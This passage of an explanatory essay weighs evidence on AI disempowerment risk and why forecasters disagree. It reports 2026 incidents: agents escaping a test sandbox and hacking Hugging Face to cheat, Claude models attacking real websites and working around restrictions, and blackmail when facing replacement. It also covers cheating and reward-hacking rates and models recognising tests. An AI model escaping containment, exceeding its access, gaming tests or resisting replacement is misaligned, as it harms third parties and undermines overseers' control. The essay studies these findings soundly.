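| Step, by 2070 | Sceptical | Carlsmith, 2021 | Worried |
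|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems are possible and affordable | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 15% | 40% | 85% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 1% | 5% | 50% |

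Choosing more extreme numbers would give a lower or higher risk, but a forecaster also has to allow for the chance that her own view is wrong. A sceptic who thinks there is a 5% chance that the worried column is right can't put the risk below 2.5% (5% × 50%). A worrier who thinks there is a 10% chance that the sceptical column is right can't put it much above 90%, even if she is otherwise certain of disaster. A forecaster can therefore justify a figure close to 0% or 100% only by showing that the other side's arguments have almost no chance of being right, which neither side has done.

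The arguments alone can justify a probability of anywhere from about 1% to about 50% that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith left out gradual disempowerment and other routes, which is a reason to go somewhat higher than the estimate his method gives. The range for extinction starts lower, because AI could take power without killing everyone. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is consistent with a 3% chance of disempowerment if about one case in eight ends in extinction.

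## What does the observed behaviour of AI systems show?

The arguments are compatible with probabilities from about 1% to about 50%, so forecasters on both sides look for evidence in how AI systems behave. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and developers reported training some kinds of misbehaviour out of their models. Worried forecasters tend to cite the break-ins, while sceptics tend to cite the training. Bayes' rule shows how much either piece of evidence should change a forecaster's probability.

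Take the worried view to be that AI far more capable than people, built with roughly present methods, would probably take power, and that people would fail to stop it. On the sceptical view, people would probably keep such AI under control. Suppose a reader gives the worried view a credence of 5%, then learns that AI agents hacked a company to cheat on a test. She thinks that something like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if the worried view is right, and a 60% chance if the sceptical view is right. Her new credence is

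(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Her p(doom) is a different number, but it also rises, from about 3.5% to 4.6% if she thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance on the worried view and a 1% chance on the sceptical view.

She can't repeat this calculation for every incident in the news. Five independent incidents with the same probabilities would raise her estimate from 5% to 29%. But if all five happened because developers reward agents for passing tests, she learns little from the last four.

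### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of AI's abilities is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, usually at a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week.

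A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, judged by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. A model with a two-hour horizon has a success rate of about half across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

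The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR employee describes an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released early this year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

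METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Software can check the answers, which makes it easier for developers to train models on similar problems. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

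*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths in both grew at METR's rate, real work would be a year and a half behind the extrapolation. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

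The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. Disempowerment would require capable systems, because weak ones could neither overpower people nor replace them in the economy. But a capable system might still serve people's interests, or people might stop it.

The worried and sceptical views are both about what happens once AI is very capable, so fast progress is about equally likely on either view. It raises p(doom) by making very capable AI more likely. Sceptics who expected AI to stay weak therefore have to revise their forecasts more than those who expected people to control it.

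### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known incident took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped from a test environment with limited internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for answers so they could cheat on the test (Small, 2026).

OpenAI published a technical report in August and let outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Two METR employees and a contractor carried out the investigation, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more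 than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security had.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found tests in which its Claude models had attacked real systems, including a company's website. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop.

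The false instructions only partly excuse Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

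A sceptic who regards AI as an unreliable tool would also have expected some of these incidents. Companies run so many tests that even very rare failures will turn up. If one run in 100 million went badly wrong, a search of 481 million transcripts would find about five. But the Hugging Face breach counts against one sceptical argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control partly by limiting what AI systems can reach, and hundreds of agents got past such limits at a company that specialises in AI. This is a reason to think the breach was somewhat more likely if the worried view is right, perhaps by a factor like the 1.5 in the example.

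### Finishing a task or seeking power

An AI agent seeks power when it gathers money, computers or passwords that its task doesn't require. Breaking into a database to find an answer is different, because the agent is using forbidden access to finish its task. The known incidents are of this second kind. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic's models were attempting the exercises they had been given.

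The distinction is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to value power for its own sake, only to find it useful for other things. The agents at OpenAI found unauthorised access useful and took it, but they lacked a broad, lasting goal that would give them a reason to keep taking more. A sceptic can say that they would have had no further use for Hugging Face after the test, while a worried forecaster can reply that a longer and more ambitious task would have given them more uses for it.

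In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) tested for power-seeking more directly by giving Google's Gemini models ordinary coding work that included an opportunity to seek power. Without special prompting, the models never schemed. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently.

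Models have behaved worse in artificial scenarios. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company that planned to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. In newer case studies from Anthropic, models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model.

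Models can therefore do such things, but Google did not observe them doing so unprompted in its realistic setting. Suppose, again for illustration, that this result had a 95% chance of occurring if the sceptical view is right and a 70% chance if the worried view is right, since the worried view allows present models to be harmless. The result would then lower a 5% credence in the worried view to 3.7%.

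### How often models cheat

AI agents cheat often enough for the rate to be measured. In December, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

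| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is 78 times the lowest, and some of the most capable models cheat least. If present training methods made cheating unavoidable, we would expect every model to cheat often. The differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating a lot, which is evidence for the sceptical view, at least about this kind of misbehaviour.

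A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of hacking problems. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that they cheated in 33.0% of runs under the basic instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more after being told not to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it.

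Agents that behave well alone may also behave badly in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

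Gray Swan's 0.8% figure is therefore a poor predictor of what a thousand copies of the same model would do with a shared message board, such as the one OpenAI's agents had in July.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline that petty cheating predicts something worse, and an experiment by Anthropic gives this claim some support. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes how an experimental model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to more dangerous behaviour, but not how often this happens in models that developers have trained to be safe.

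### Can developers fix the problems?

Blackmail is the clearest case of a problem that developers found and then reduced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet texts that portray AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and that the company says its newer models no longer do it.

A model could learn to pass one test without becoming any safer elsewhere, so the training method matters more than the test result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving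 advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents explaining Anthropic's principles also helped.

If the worried view is right, training should tend to produce good behaviour only where developers can check for it. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over to new situations, so their result favours the sceptical view. But in December, Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

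The team has also given up on fully explaining neural networks and now works on tools that can improve safety sooner. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Developers who can't reliably read a model's goals have to infer them from its behaviour, so they could miss a goal the model has had no reason to act on.

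Companies have caught and corrected failures, but often late. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's agents began the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, ten days before the main attack began, and that the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

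Both companies then made changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. These corrections show that people can stop present systems and learn from their mistakes, as sceptics expect. The ignored alert shows that a warning does little good if the person who receives it underestimates the danger. Neither the corrections nor the ignored alert is strong evidence about a system that could do irreversible damage before anyone responded.

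### From present systems to stronger ones

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If it does nothing wrong in n independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit at that confidence level is 0.1%, so a model that performs 10 million tasks a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model stays the same, whereas forecasts of disempowerment concern models that haven't been built, in untested situations.

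A stronger model could behave differently even with the same goals. Carlsmith warned that a system might wait until an attempt to take power was likely to succeed. Good behaviour from a model too weak to take power is therefore likely on both views. As models become more capable, their work will also be harder to check, and developers may give them more access because earlier models behaved well.

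Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the temptation looks like a trap. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises an alignment test, its score is little evidence for either view over the other. This problem affects Krakovna and colleagues' result less than most, because their models seldom seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

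Some differences may make the future look better. A model that treats its situation as simulated may do things it would refuse to do in reality, so artificial tests can exaggerate the danger. More capable models may also interpret people's intentions more accurately. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the two differ in more than capability.

### What would separate the two views

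More reports of cheating will do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. The table shows how three possible observations by 2030 would change a 5% credence in the worried view. The probabilities in the second and third columns are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance if the worried view is right | Chance if the sceptical view is right | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
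|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some leading models still cheat on tests | 99% | 95% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| In ordinary use and without prompting, agents repeatedly gather money or computers that their tasks don't require | 40% | 4% | 34% | 3.2% |
| Models become far more capable and misbehave less and less, even in tests they can't recognise | 20% | 70% | 1.5% | 12% |

Agents gathering resources that no task required would be the most alarming of the three, because neither a software fault nor an attempt to pass a test would easily explain it. Not seeing this would be only mildly reassuring. If the worried view is right, systems might still not try it until they were strong enough to succeed, so the table lists its chance as only 40% in that case.

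Researchers can start collecting evidence on the third observation now. They would have to test each new generation of models with the same kinds of incentive to misbehave, in settings realistic enough that the models don't detect the test, and include large groups of agents as well as single ones. A steady fall in misbehaviour would be good evidence for the sceptics' view. If misbehaviour fell only in tests that models can detect, the worried view would become more likely.

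## Why do informed people still disagree after debating the evidence?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid worried and sceptical forecasters to try to narrow their disagreement through discussion. Both times, their estimates ended almost as far apart as they began, even though both groups can read the same incident reports and test results.

### Four months of persuasion

Before the XPT began, its organisers knew that ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). They therefore built the XPT around argument, in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team another team's arguments.

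According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had an incentive to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, also asked teams to change people's views "in the right direction".

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views. The AI experts finished at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The two groups agreed on topics with plenty of past data, such as global warming, but disagreed about things that have never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes.

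Peter McCluskey, a worried superforecaster who took part, blamed the format for the continued disagreement. Teams had 59 questions to cover, which left little time for the most important ones, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as hype, and he could not get them to look more closely. His main success was in pointing someone who thought AI could not understand cause and effect to existing research on the subject. If McCluskey was right, people with more time, fewer questions and better-informed opponents should have converged.

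### A longer argument between fewer people

FRI studied this disagreement in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks debating whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They argued online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and most of the sceptics also questioned outside specialists in AI risk.

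| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion. An AI takeover that left most people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

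Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the reaction of governments and the public to AI. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result well. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. Sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources, and worried participants could explain why killing everyone would be hard. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. FRI also chose these 22 people because they disagreed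 strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030. The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar group will conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

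Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

An average of their views gives METR a 22% chance of finding the abilities. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore

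0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the question would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement. It would do so mainly by reassuring Yael if METR finds nothing. If METR does find the abilities, the two will be further apart in percentage points than before.

No other question could have been expected to shift the sceptics' estimates much more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 1%, so a low estimate implies that alarming evidence is unlikely to turn up.

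People may also be wrong about how future events would change their views. The worried group first spent about ten minutes estimating the risk if two AI disasters occurred, the second much larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, their median estimate was 17%.

One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem from a list that included the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of November 2026 seems to qualify, although a mathematician guided the work and under the rules a panel must judge whether AI supplied the key pieces. The sceptics had given an AI solution by 2030 a 20% chance, and the worried group 10%. But neither group thought such a proof would change their estimates of the risk much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% with a proof and 0.10% without one, and the median worried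 participant's would be 20% with a proof and about 24% without one.

The summer's break-ins bear on another crux, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The definition of seeking power includes hacking that the AI does on its own, so OpenAI's agents may have met that part of the question. But stopping a test may not count as disabling a system. The deadline for the METR question is the end of 2030.

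### Agreement about a longer future

The two groups agreed on some points. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They were also fairly close on whether, in the next thousand years, AI will cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

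| Period in which AI causes such an outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

Sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at about 30%, mostly after 2100, while the worried group put it at 40%, mostly before 2100. Sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2450, and the worried group expected this by 2045. Several sceptics thought even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high, so they would not necessarily oppose precautions.

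Still, the agreement is weaker than the totals suggest. Human extinction and a miserable but surviving population both count as terrible outcomes, and the groups expected them in different proportions. The median chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 0.02% in one group and 12% in the other. The disagreement extends beyond whether a few people would survive a disaster, because the groups also gave very different chances, 1% and 32%, that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century.

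### Newcomers are easier to move

Discussion can change people's minds when they have not heard the arguments before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then a Harvard physicist raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Both men co-wrote the study.

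Among the 89 people who answered before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The study compares the same people at two times, so self-selection does not by itself explain the rise. But other audiences might respond differently, because people who choose to hear a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may be more willing than most to believe him. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the study overstates the rise. The study also had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to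 agree with what they had just heard.

The pattern still fits FRI's results. Newcomers at Harvard heard several arguments for the first time, whereas people who already knew the subject heard few new ones. Neither result shows which estimate is correct. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the newcomers' estimates by as much as Soares raised them.

### Where the arguments part ways

Experts who still disagree after hearing each other's arguments must reject some of the premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for those premises in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Three language models broke the guests' arguments into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found 7,526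 pairs with contradictory conclusions.

For each pair, the models identified root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved their others.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

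The guests stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence uncontrollable, both treat extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to defend people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks that systems will modify themselves and that humanity will not get a second chance after a serious failure.

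This is good evidence that the public argument is mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues accept that the arguments are weaker evidence about why people hold their views, because podcast guests may give reasons other than the ones that persuaded them.

### What keeps the two sides apart

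Much of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

Under Bayes' rule, sharing evidence does not remove a difference in starting probabilities. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and a worried forecaster starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Both then see evidence of danger and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10. The sceptic moves to 1% and the worried forecaster to 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the worried forecaster's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's, as they were before. Only extremely strong evidence would bring their probabilities close together.

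Informed people often disagree about how much, or in which direction, the same evidence should change their estimate of the risk. Ten participants said their estimate would rise if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight said it would fall, and four said it would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both groups of participants included people on each side.

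A second explanation is that the groups put the burden of proof in different places. Sceptics distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour. The METR finding would have multiplied their median estimate by ten. A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted would have cut the worried group's median from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. Sceptics also thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A rule about who has the burden of proof can't settle this disagreement, because each group treats a different outcome as normal.

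Different expectations about how society will respond to AI are the best-supported explanation, because changes in those expectations moved some estimates during the project. One worried participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Yet when FRI asked the worried group to estimate the risk if the US government did or did not adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, the medians were 20% with the policies and 23% without them. The group had apparently underestimated how much a serious political response would reassure them. Sceptics already expected such a response. They gave a median 20% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group.

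Group loyalty is harder to separate from reasonable trust. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters came to put extinction at 5% or more, and the median worried participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Most sceptics would ignore the researchers' change of mind. But a sceptic already thinks those researchers are too worried, so even without group loyalty, she would learn little from their moving partway towards her view. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence than that they were following their group.

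Loyalty also doesn't explain why estimates varied within each group. The worried participants' final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the highest sceptical estimate, 2%, was closer to the lowest worried estimate than to those of most sceptics.

### Should they have moved anyway?

Philosophers also ask how people should respond to such disagreements. Two people are epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but one calculates that each person owes $43 and the other calculates $45. Christensen and Adam Elga hold the equal-weight view, on which each friend should become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. Neither can break the tie by pointing to her own calculation, because that calculation is what they are disputing.

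Thomas Kelly has defended the steadfast view. If the first friend added correctly, the figures on the bill support $43, and her companion's mistake does not change that. She may keep her answer if her reasoning is in fact better, but not merely because it is hers. Kelly later gave the companion's opinion some weight as evidence, but still thought the quality of the original reasoning mattered.

On the equal-weight view, a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 25% should meet in the middle, which is about 12.6% if they average their probabilities and 1.8% if they take the geometric mean of their odds. FRI's participants did not do this, but they could defend themselves by denying that they were peers. Elga himself thought that opponents on complicated moral and political subjects disagree about so many related matters that neither has reason to regard the other as equally reliable. AI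 may be such a subject, because sceptics and worriers disagree about theoretical arguments, the pace of change and the competence of governments.

Christensen would reply that a person needs grounds for discounting her opponent that do not depend on the disputed reasoning. She could not conclude that he has poor judgement just because he believes in a 25% risk. The XPT provides some independent evidence for treating the two sides as peers, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the short-term questions. But none of those questions tested judgement about extinction.

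On the steadfast view, the sceptic can stay at 0.1% if her reasoning is better, but she still has to allow for the chance that it isn't. If she thinks one of the two estimates is right, she can keep her own below 0.2% only by giving the worried forecaster less than a 1 in 250 chance of being right. The worried forecaster can give the sceptic a 1 in 5 chance and still be at about 20%.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, faced this choice when the XPT's results came out. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and people he had good reason to respect had put it far lower. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He went no further because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were ones he had heard before and thought poor. Kelly's view permits this if the arguments really were poor. But the superforecasters had also heard the other side and found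 it unconvincing, so they could cite Kelly's view to justify staying at 0.38%.

Some philosophers think the same evidence can justify more than one probability, so people with different starting assumptions may both be reasonable. That might justify a gap between 5% and 10%, but it is much harder to believe that the same evidence justifies both 0.1% and 25%. If it doesn't, at least one of FRI's two groups should have changed its forecast a lot, but after eight weeks of argument neither group had found a way to show that the other was the one that should change.

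## How does social influence within a community affect what its members find credible?

The worried and sceptical forecasters who debated for FRI formed their views among different colleagues, with different reading and different ideas about good reasoning. If the members of a group get their views from one another, agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

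### How two people can lead a crowd

People can copy one another for good reasons and still all end up wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this happens in an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

Imagine farmers deciding one after another whether to plant a new crop, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer runs a small private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. She can see what earlier farmers planted but not the results of their trials.

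Ada goes first. Her trial favours the new crop, so she plants it. Ben can tell from her choice how her trial went. If his own trial also favours the new crop, he plants it. If it doesn't, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he plants the new crop.

Cleo's trial suggests that the new crop is worse. Ada's choice puts the odds that it is better at 2 to 1. Ben's choice is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, because he might have tossed a coin. Cleo's own trial halves the odds, which leaves them at 2 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, or a 56% chance that the new crop is better, so she plants it too. Dev knows that Cleo would have planted it whatever her trial showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. Like her, he plants the crop whatever his own trial shows, and so does everyone after him.

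Cascades start quickly. If each trial is right with probability p, the chance that no cascade has begun after an even number n of farmers is

(p − p²)^(n/2).

With p = 2/3, this is 22% after two farmers and 0.05% after ten. The chance that the village ends up in the wrong cascade is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)) ≈ 29%.

A farmer who relied only on her own trial would be wrong 33% of the time, so the whole village's agreement is hardly better evidence than one trial. If 101 farmers had published their results instead, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

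Cascades are also fragile. The farmers can all work out that the village is relying on one or two trials, so a single good public trial could make them all switch.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. They picked one of two urns at random without telling the students which. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. Each student in turn looked at one ball in private and then publicly guessed the urn, earning money for a correct guess. In most rounds where the early guesses made a cascade possible, later students followed those guesses even when their own ball suggested the other urn, and some of these cascades led them to the wrong urn.

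The cascade model best fits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to join a safety organisation or sign a letter. Someone who says "about 8%" reveals more than someone who says "yes", and if she also gives her reasons, others can see her evidence as well as her conclusion. Open argument therefore protects a community from cascades, provided that its members check the arguments. When they can't check a premise about AI, they can rely only on other people's choices.

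### When seeing other people's guesses helps

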